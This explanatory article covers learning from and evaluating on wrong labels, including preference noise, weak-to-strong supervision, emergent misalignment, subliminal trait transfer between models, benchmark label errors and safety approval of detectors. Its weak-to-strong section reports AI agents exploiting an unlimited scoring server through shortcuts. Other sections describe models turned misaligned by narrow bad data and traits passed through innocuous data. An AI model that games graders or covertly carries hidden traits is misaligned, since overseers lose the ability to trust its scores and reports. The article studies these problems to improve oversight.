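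Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, flips multiply the bound on the model's error by 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a developer would need about 2.8 times as many comparisons to get the same bound with 20% flips, and 25 times as many with 40%. The method also requires a value for ε, which developers have to tune in practice, and it assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be flipped.

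Real judges probably err more on some comparisons than on others. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this kind of error by flipping choices depending on the length of the answers. When 20% or more of the choices were flipped this way, Dr.DPO, which explicitly models noise, did worse than plain DPO.

Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO estimates a separate ε for each comparison from the answers' lengths, the predictability of their text, and the model's own margin. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, training favors the answer that the judge rejected. This can correct a judge's careless errors, but the estimate depends partly on the model's existing preferences, so it risks confirmation bias if the judge had information that the model lacked.

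A method can improve results without finding the errors. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) won 53% to 55% of comparisons against plain DPO trained on clean data, even though 10% to 30% of the pairs in its own training data were flipped. Its corrections fell on flipped pairs about twice as often as chance would predict. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did about as well, although its corrections were no better targeted than chance. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from making the model less confident about all its training data.

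### Estimating each judge's reliability

If several people judge each comparison, developers can estimate who is reliable without knowing the right answers. Huang and colleagues give each judge a transition matrix for three labels (first answer better, tie, second answer better) and proceed as follows:

1. Start with a guess at each judge's matrix.
2. For each comparison, calculate how probable each true label is, given the votes and the matrices.
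3. Recalculate each matrix from how often the judge's votes match those probable labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.
5. Drop the comparisons whose most probable label is a tie, and train on the others, giving more weight to those on which reliable judges agree.

Suppose three judges compare answers A and B. One answer must be better, and before the judging each is equally likely to be. One judge is right 90% of the time and prefers A, while the other two are each right 60% of the time and prefer B. The odds in favor of A are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 4 to 1, so the method selects A even though most of the judges prefer B.

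Huang and colleagues combined this with DPO on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives win rates against an early version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions.

| Training | Llama, MultiPref | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, MultiPref | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.9% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 35.0% | 78.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO with reliability | 46.6% | 36.7% | 77.1% | 76.9% |

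Estimating reliability helped in three of the four cases, but only the gain for Llama on MultiPref was statistically significant. On HelpSteer2, Llama ended about where it started. That dataset doesn't identify its judges, so the researchers used each vote's position in the list instead, which may have made the estimates less accurate. For Llama on MultiPref, simply dropping the comparisons that judges felt least sure about raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half the full gain.

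Judges can also report how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learn from the data how large a reward difference each grade represents. The grades preserve information about close calls that is lost when judges only pick the better answer.

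None of these methods can find an error that most judges share. They rate a judge's reliability by agreement with the answer that the other judges' votes suggest, so a lone expert who spots a subtle flaw can get a low score, and so can someone from a cultural minority. This becomes more serious as models write code or proofs that few people can check. Adding more judges of the same ability would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the shared error.

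### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using a weak model in place of the human judge:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then let it label new examples.
2. Train a much stronger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.
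4. Calculate the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student can outperform its teacher because it may already have learned the task in pretraining, so the labels mainly need to identify which task to do.

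When trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks between that teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra loss term encouraged it to make confident predictions. Results were poor on reward modeling, the task closest to judging chatbot answers. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. GPT-4's pretraining data also included a lot of human-level work, whereas a future model's superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

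Three papers from 2025 found more limits to weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested image classifiers whose weak teachers had learned from a different distribution. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* found larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size, which is discouraging for people who supervise far more capable models. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* proves that, in its theoretical setting, training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer, because adding more labels doesn't remove their bias.

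Newer methods are more selective about the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal signals to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student on those. Each student can then teach a stronger one. Such a predictor has to learn from questions with known answers, so it is hardest to check on the questions where people most need it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research weak-to-strong training. The task was to predict which chat answer people preferred, using a weak model of 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on separate math and coding tasks.

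Another of the agents' leading methods had scored 0.78 in the small experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates how the weak teacher's error rate varies between examples. It depends on the strong model already having clear preferences of its own, and these were too faint in the production data.

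The agents could also submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the true labels. The agents found shortcuts, such as identifying which model had written a piece of code and whether that model was usually right. People overseeing a model more capable than they are won't have true labels to guide them in this way. They would have to develop a method on tasks with known answers and hope it also works where the answers are unknown.

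### Learning from a model's own majority answers

A developer can also train a model without a teacher. The model answers each question many times, its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that match it. This works for questions with short final answers, such as math problems, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most frequent answer in their math task was often correct.

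Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 25% of the time. Training rewards the most common answer, so the right answer becomes more likely. On a second problem, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time. Training then makes that wrong answer more likely until the model gives it every time, which is another case of confirmation bias. The reward rises toward 100% on both problems, so developers can't use it to tell which one the model gets wrong. In the extreme case, a model could earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question.

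*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) tested reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards, and rewards derived from the model itself. In models that generalized, training reward and performance on new tasks rose together for a long time. In models whose reward quickly reached its maximum, training mostly led to memorization. Llama 3.2 3B failed in all three settings, but succeeded in all of them when the researchers first trained it on more text from the subject and on written-out reasoning.

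A reward that levels off early is a useful warning sign, but overseers also need some problems whose answers they can verify independently. Majority voting adds no outside information, so if a model is confidently wrong about something its judges can't check, more of its own votes will only make it more confident.

### Narrow wrong data with broad effects

Wrong training data can also change a model's behavior on subjects the data doesn't cover. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025.

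*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports emergent misalignment in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice in several subjects. Good advice on the same subjects didn't have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for oversight because judges are most likely to approve subtle errors. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice also caused misalignment. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment.

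*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect training examples and found that accuracy and safety both dropped sharply when 10% were incorrect. It calls 10% to 25% incorrect data the danger zone, and describes models as catastrophically unreliable once less than half of the data is correct. These results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they don't establish 10% as a safe limit for other models or other kinds of error.

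Diluting bad data with good data may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, harmless behavior, then tested it with instructions that set up a coding task. Misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code grew, though on some questions they were most common at intermediate shares. A model can pass an ordinary safety test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data, so the 200 harmless examples may have fixed less than they seemed to.

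However, some reported effects may not be specific to bad data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences, for which a judge model rated 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned. Another study had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. Fine-tuning of any kind may weaken a model's safety training or its general ability, and a judge model can misclassify the result as malice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that addresses this by comparing each model with one fine-tuned on similar but harmless data and measuring lost ability separately. Low misalignment rates from studies without such a comparison are weak evidence that bad data caused the misalignment.

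The main lesson for oversight is that testing a model only on the subject of its new training data isn't enough. In the federated tuning experiment described earlier, scores on ordinary questions also stayed stable while safety fell sharply. Developers should test widely and include prompts that look like the training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even data without any visible errors can transmit unwanted behavior. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment, from 2025:

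1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Have it complete an unrelated task, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student model on these responses.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student often answers "cats", although its training samples contain only numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers filter out any visible reference to the trait before training the student on 10,000 samples. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

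The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. One explanation is that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the teacher's internal signals. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same starting parameters can reproduce those changes most easily by learning a similar vector, which also makes it love cats.

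According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different things. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removed the effect. But finding them requires knowing which traits to compare, which a developer worried about an unknown trait doesn't know.

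It is unclear how general the effect is. Researchers have reproduced it with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small Qwen and Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to fine-tuning with LoRA. The GPT results can't settle whether LoRA is the cause, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Preference data may also pass a teacher model's traits to a student. In one variant, the teacher only selects existing comparisons that fit its trait. Careful reading, even by capable human judges, is a poor defense, because the trait lies in the pattern of selection and every selected comparison could seem reasonable on its own. This matters for developers who use one model to write, grade or filter training data for its successor, because the two often share a base model. Developers can record which model produced or selected each example, use a model with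 a different base for that work where possible, and test the student for traits they would not want its teacher to have.

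## Measuring performance when test labels are wrong

Suppose the four hospitals score two detectors on all 100,000 X-rays against the labels extracted from reports. One detector is perfect, and the other has learned to repeat every error the extraction program made.

The program labeled 9,800 images as collapsed, but only 8,000 of them truly show a collapse. The perfect detector flags those 8,000, so its measured sensitivity is 8,000 / 9,800 = 81.6%. It does not flag 88,200 of the 90,200 images labeled as not collapsed, so its measured specificity is 97.8%.

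| Detector | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 81.6% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats the program's errors | 100% | 100% | 80% | 98% |

The hospitals would choose the detector that misses one collapse in five if they relied on the measured scores. If training and test labels contain the same errors, a model that learns those errors scores higher than one that avoids them.

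Which label errors distort a score most depends on how common the disease is. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi et al., 2025) simulated a perfect model on 10,000 cases, 10% of them diseased. When the labels caught every diseased case but had a specificity of 90%, the model appeared to be only 53% sensitive, because 900 healthy cases were labeled diseased along with the 1,000 real ones. In the hospital example, removing the 1,800 false positives would raise the perfect detector's measured sensitivity to 100%, while correcting the 2,000 missed collapses would raise it only to 84.7%. Missed collapses matter more than false positives in training, so labels that are good enough for training may not be good enough for testing, and vice versa.

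### A benchmark score that is too high

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letters and invoices. Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all of it in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The highest published accuracy, 98.8%, is higher than the share of labels that are correct.

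A model with that score disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels. If the test labels are wrong as often as the rest, the model must have repeated nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones, and its true accuracy is at most 90.7%.

Other flaws in the dataset help explain how a model could do this. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model can repeat the label it saw there. Most pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and a classifier that used only these codes reached 69% accuracy. Larson and Leach fixed the labels and the other defects, then retrained 13 models. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points, which suggests that the wrong labels had lowered these models' accuracy more than the shortcuts had raised it.

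### ImageNet, relabeled

ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the set. The annotators drew boxes around every object that a viewer would notice immediately, and revised the class definitions as problems came up.

About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 4,150 images, the labeled object was not present, and another 1,886 images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had several valid labels. One photograph labeled "barbershop" also shows a television and a wall clock, but a model that answered "television" would have been marked wrong.

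The next table gives accuracy on the 48,114 images with at least one valid class. Under the new labels, any valid class counts as correct. The last column combines the published results for the 4,150 images whose original label was wrong.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | New labels, wrongly labeled images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Language model that reads images | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45% |
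| GPT-5.4 | Language model that reads images | 72.5% | 77.6% | 44% |
| SigLIP2-g | Matches images to text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 40% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 34% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 34% |

The language models gained 5 to 6 points, partly because the new scoring is more lenient. EVA-02 remained far ahead overall, but the order of the models was almost reversed on the wrongly labeled images. The published figures imply that EVA-02 predicted the original, incorrect label on at least a third of those images. With 1,000 classes, chance is unlikely to explain this. EVA-02 probably learned the labeling habits of the training set, although some wrong labels may name a class that looks similar.

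The new labels may favor some models too. Annotators could see suggestions from an image-text model and, in a later checking phase, from language models, so the labels could be biased toward the answers such models tend to give. The annotators were also not wildlife experts, and some classes are animal species that even experts find hard to tell apart.

### Benchmarks built from failures

When models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the images that models still get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new ImageNet labels to check how many such images were mislabeled. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels failed on the same 1,892 images. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

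A good classifier fails on a correctly labeled image only if the image is hard. On a mislabeled image, it counts as failing whenever it recognizes what is there. Each additional classifier therefore removes many correctly labeled images from the filtered set, because some classifier usually gets them right, but few mislabeled ones. The result follows from

share wrong after filtering = share wrong before × (share of mislabeled images kept / share of all images kept)

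Guo's figures imply that about 21% of mislabeled images passed the filter, but fewer than 2% of correctly labeled ones. Since 11.1% of all images were mislabeled and the filter kept 3.8% of all images, about 61% of the images it kept were mislabeled (0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038 = 0.61). If the hospitals built a hard test set from images where a perfect detector disagreed with the report labels, all 3,800 images in it would be mislabeled.

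About half of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark, come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label. How much correcting the labels changes the scores depends on the scoring rule. When Guo added the newly found classes to the accepted answers but still accepted the original labels, including wrong ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only classes that were in the image, and excluding images with no valid class, changed the score from 64.3% to 65.3%, which is within the margin of error. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

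ImageNet-A, another benchmark of failures, is an exception. One annotator labeled a sample of 200 images without seeing any model's output and couldn't decide on 60 of them. Of the other 140, 10% were mislabeled (95% interval 5% to 16%), about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-A's filtering classifier could choose among only 200 classes, which makes a filter look strict without concentrating errors as much. People then picked out clear photographs of a single object. When Guo applied a similar automatic filter to ImageNet's own images, 24% of those it kept were mislabeled, so the manual selection probably removed many errors. The sample was small, however, and if all 60 undecided images were mislabeled, ImageNet-A's error rate in the sample would be 37%.

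Two recent vision-language models also judged these images. Their joint verdict caught only one of the 14 errors the annotator found, although the same models had caught about two-thirds of the errors among hard ImageNet images. A model that judges well on one benchmark can therefore fail on another.

### Rankings before and after correction

Text-to-SQL systems turn questions in ordinary language into database queries. A benchmark runs the system's query and a reference query, and counts the answer as correct if the results match. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one widely used set, BIRD Mini-Dev, and 62.8% of those they could check in another, Spider 2.0-Snow. In one faulty example, the question was about enrollment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query included kindergarten.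 Their definition of error is broad and includes ambiguous questions, which appeared in about 30% of the faulty BIRD examples.

Researchers took 100 random BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that had errors, and retested 16 systems. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order.

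The new ranking is uncertain too. With 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Jin and Zhu also rewrote 19 of the questions, so the corrected test is partly a different one. Their results are better evidence that the old ranking is unreliable than that CHESS is the best system. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of BIRD's full development set is wrong, and calculates that a system needs a lead of about 5.1 points before its advantage is believable. The top systems rank in a similar order on BIRD's hidden test set, but this may not be independent confirmation, because the two sets could share annotation habits.

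Rankings are sometimes more stable. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier work on KITTI's pedestrians to seven classes and three more datasets. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, all six detectors scored lower on the corrected labels, by up to 5 points, but only adjacent detectors in the ranking swapped places. The KITTI results were very different. The table shows average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.

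| Detector | Fine-tuned on KITTI | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |

Grounding DINO, which accepts any class name as text, rose from fourth place to first. The fine-tuned detectors had apparently learned which objects KITTI's annotators tended to leave out. Some of those omissions were deliberate, so the fine-tuned detectors lost some of their points for following the dataset's rules. A car maker that needs to detect distant pedestrians would still care more about the corrected score.

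Penquitt and colleagues describe missing boxes as the main problem in all four datasets, which holds when all objects are included. But among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, badly placed boxes were more common than missing ones in three of the four datasets. The corrected labels still miss an estimated 4% to 12% of visible objects, depending on the dataset.

### Building an expert reference set

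The hospitals can avoid most of these problems by testing on labels that don't come from the extraction program:

1. Define a positive label, as in the audit.
2. Draw a random sample of the patients the detector will serve, and keep their images out of training and out of the choice of settings.
3. Have at least two experts label each image independently, without seeing the recorded label or any model's output.
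4. Have a senior expert settle disagreements, with "uncertain" as a possible answer.
5. If an image has several valid answers, record all of them, and decide before testing how to score them.
6. Fix the labels, test every model on them, and report the results on both the original and the corrected labels.

The definition in step 1 can change which model looks best. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) studied 650 patients in Cambridge. They had the same two radiologists label the X-rays without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the X-rays. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative on the images.

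For fluid around the lungs, both sets of labels ranked the models in nearly the same order. For atelectasis, where part of the lung loses air, the two rankings of the fine-tuned image-text models had a correlation of only about 0.2. Collapsed lungs were too rare in the data for a similar comparison. Neither set of labels is right for every use, because a detector that alerts doctors to visible collapses needs image labels, while a model that estimates whether a patient has a disease needs labels that also draw on other evidence.

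Step 3 matters because people tend to accept a suggested answer. Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators who saw a proposed class with annotators who didn't. The proposal raised the share of votes for that class by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but had no such effect on KITTI. Another bias arises when experts review only the images where a model's prediction differs from the recorded label. Suppose the two differ on 40 of 1,000 images, and the experts decide the model is right on 25 of them. The model's measured accuracy rises from 96.0% to 98.5%, but any images where the prediction and the label share the same error still count as correct.

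Adjudication is needed because even specialists often disagree on subtle findings. In the Cambridge study, the two radiologists' agreement on atelectasis had a kappa of only 0.15 when they read images. When they read reports, kappa was at least 0.80 for every finding. When the two radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study disagreed, usually one saw the labeled disease and the other saw nothing or couldn't tell. A third expert can settle some of these cases, and the rest should stay labeled "uncertain".

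For step 5, the hospitals could report a lenient score that accepts any valid answer and a strict one that accepts only the main finding. Reporting results on the original labels in step 6 allows comparison with earlier studies. If a model does much better on the original labels than on the corrected ones, it has probably learned the original errors.

### How many test images are enough?

If n is the number of collapsed lungs in the test set and p is the measured sensitivity, the 95% margin of error is roughly

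1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The next table uses a sensitivity of 90% and assumes that 10% of patients have a collapse, 20% of them small.

| Test set | Collapses | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, small collapses only | 20 | ±13 points |
| 250 images from one hospital | 25 | ±12 points |
| 1,000 images | 100 | ±6 points |
| 4,000 images | 400 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The formula becomes unreliable for small samples, where the Wilson interval is better. If a detector catches 22 of one hospital's 25 collapses, or 88%, the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 96%. These intervals account only for chance in the choice of patients, not for errors in the experts' labels, so the true uncertainty is larger.

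To compare two detectors on the same images, the hospitals should look at the collapses that only one detector caught. Suppose detector A catches 90 of 100 and detector B catches 86, with seven caught only by A and three only by B. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so this 4-point lead is weak evidence that A is better.

A random sample would need about 5,000 images to include 100 small collapses. The hospitals could instead include more patients who are likely to have small collapses, for example because a later CT scan showed one, and then give those patients less weight in the overall score. They shouldn't choose images by whether a detector failed on them, since that would also concentrate label errors in the sample.

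Estimating how many labels in a benchmark are wrong also takes a large sample. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested this on the new ImageNet labels, using images of which 8.1% had a wrong original label. It reports that auditors would typically have to check about 1,400 to 1,540 labels to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points. About 700 would be enough if they fixed the sample size in advance. They need the larger sample to be able to look at the estimate after every label and stop as soon as it is precise enough.

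### Correcting a score with known error rates

If the hospitals know the program's error rates, they can try to calculate a detector's true performance from its score on the report labels. Suppose a detector flags 10,800 of the 100,000 images, and the program labeled 7,236 of those as collapsed. The detector's measured sensitivity is 7,236 / 9,800 = 73.8%.

Let a be the number of flagged images that truly show a collapse and b the number that don't. The program labels 80% of true collapses and 2% of other images as collapsed. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's, then

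a + b = 10,800

0.80a + 0.02b = 7,236

The solution is a = 9,000 and b = 1,800. The detector's true sensitivity is therefore 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%, and its true specificity is 98%.

The calculation fails if the detector and the program tend to make the same mistakes. For the detector that repeats all the program's errors, it gives a sensitivity of 123%, which is clearly impossible. A weaker correlation is more dangerous because the result can look plausible. Suppose a detector catches every larger collapse and half of the small ones, for a true sensitivity of 90%. The program also misses mostly small collapses, so the two agree more often than the formula assumes. With 10,800 flagged images as before, 7,636 of them would have a "collapsed" label. The corrected sensitivity would then be 95%, which implies only half as many misses as the detector actually makes.

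Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the range of true values that fit the data without any assumption about correlation. For this detector, sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 96%. An additional assumption can narrow the range. For example, assuming that the detector misses at least half of the collapses that the program misses lowers the upper limit to 86%. That assumption is false here, because the detector catches 70% of those collapses, so the narrower range excludes the true sensitivity of 90%.

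The assumption is more reasonable when two tests depend on the same sample. Obradović applied it to a rapid COVID-19 test that researchers had evaluated against PCR, a laboratory test. Both use swabs, and a swab that picks up no virus can make both tests miss an infection. Compared with PCR, the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. If PCR itself catches 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%.

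The hospitals can use their expert-read test images to check whether the detector's errors are related to the program's. In the example with small collapses, the detector would catch about 76 of the 80 collapses that the program also found, but only about 14 of the 20 that the program missed. With a gap that large, they should discard the corrected score and use the sensitivity measured on the expert-read images. That measurement has a margin of 6 points, which is far narrower than the range from 58% to 96%.

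## Deciding whether a model is fit for safety-critical use

The detector in the last example catches 90% of collapsed lungs at a specificity of 98%, but the person who has to approve it can't learn from these figures what happens to the patients it misses. It catches all 8,000 larger collapses and half of the 2,000 small ones. A second detector that caught 90% of each kind would have the same sensitivity, specificity and accuracy (97.2%). The first misses 1,000 small collapses, while the second misses 800 larger ones and 200 small ones. Which is safer depends on how likely doctors are to find each kind without help, and on what can happen to the patient before they find it.

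### Tracing a flaw to an injury

An approver can trace how imperfect data could harm someone in five steps. The table shows these steps for a missed lung collapse and for a pedestrian whom annotators did not label.

| Step | Collapsed lung | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The extraction program labels 60% of small collapses as healthy | Annotators skip people on scooters because the instructions don't mention them |
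| Learned behavior | The detector misses half of small collapses | The detector treats people on scooters as background |
| Situation | A patient goes on a ventilator before a radiologist reads the X-ray | Somebody on a scooter crosses in front of a car |
| Harm | The ventilator forces more air into the chest, which can be fatal | The car brakes too late |
| Safeguard | A doctor checks the X-ray before ventilation, whatever the detector's output | A second sensor triggers braking for any obstacle |

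Each step needs its own evidence. In the collapsed-lung example, the label audit measures the flaw in the labels, and a separate test on small collapses measures the model's behavior. The hospitals' records can show how often patients are put on a ventilator before anyone has read their X-ray.

The hazard depends on how staff use the detector. Suppose X-rays currently wait four hours on average for a radiologist, and the hospitals move the 10,800 flagged ones to the front of the queue, where they wait half an hour. If radiologists read no faster than before, the other 89,200 now wait about 4 hours and 25 minutes. The 9,000 patients whose collapse the detector catches have their X-rays read three and a half hours sooner, while the 1,000 it misses wait 25 minutes longer. That trade looks good, but it becomes much worse if staff start treating unflagged X-rays as cleared and leave them until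 morning.

The pedestrian's safety depends most on how early the detector recognizes them. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 meters to stop. If the detector recognizes the pedestrian only at 15 meters, the car hits them at about 32 km/h.

Average accuracy over video frames doesn't show whether a detector's misses are spread across all pedestrians or concentrated on the same few. One detector might miss a random tenth of the frames in which each person appears. It would still detect everyone in time, because at 20 frames per second, a person visible from 60 meters away appears in more than 50 frames before the car gets too close to stop. Another detector might detect nine out of ten people in every frame but always miss the tenth. Both detect 90% of pedestrians per frame, but only a car using the second is likely to hit someone.

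A second sensor is a good safeguard only if its detector did not learn from the same incomplete annotations. Radiologists have a similar weakness as a safeguard, because the collapsed lungs that are hard for the model to detect are probably hard for people to detect too.

### An algorithm that used cost to measure need

In a well-documented case from US health care, hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. For its program, the hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

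At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of barriers to care and unequal treatment. The algorithm's cost predictions were nearly fair. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a test against the recorded costs, which served as the labels, would have found little wrong.

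In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in their label:

| Training label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
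|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

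The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues traced unequal selection to the label but did not measure whether the patients left out became sicker as a result. Other published cases cover fewer of the steps from label to harm.

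| Case | What the evidence shows | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Health-cost algorithm | A deployed system gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients | Worse health among those it left out |
| Chest drains in X-rays | A detector did worse on patients without a drain | Delayed treatment in a hospital |
| Pedestrians in KITTI | Annotators left people out, and fine-tuned detectors scored far lower once the labels included them | Collisions |

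Studies of systems in real use often give too little detail for an approver to tell which people a system fails. *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices* (Abedi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) screened 2,385 records for studies in which AI monitored people's hearts in real time, and only 19 qualified. Seven of those gave no demographic information about the participants, and only four reported lasting a week or more.

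### How annotation errors pass between suppliers

In the car industry, the company that approves a model often didn't make the labels. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from one carmaker, five suppliers and four research institutes in Europe. Their roughly 50 hours of interview material yielded 18 recurring error types, including faults in the annotation process as well as in the labels.

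| Group | Error types | Mentioned most often |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes, missing feedback, privacy omissions, missing rare cases, selection bias, unsynchronized sensors | Missing feedback, selection bias |
| Accuracy | Wrong class, badly drawn boxes, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, biased labels | Insufficient guidance |
| Consistency | Disagreement, ambiguous instructions, unknown purpose, poor hand-offs, limited review, lack of standards, mismatched sensor labels | Ambiguous instructions |

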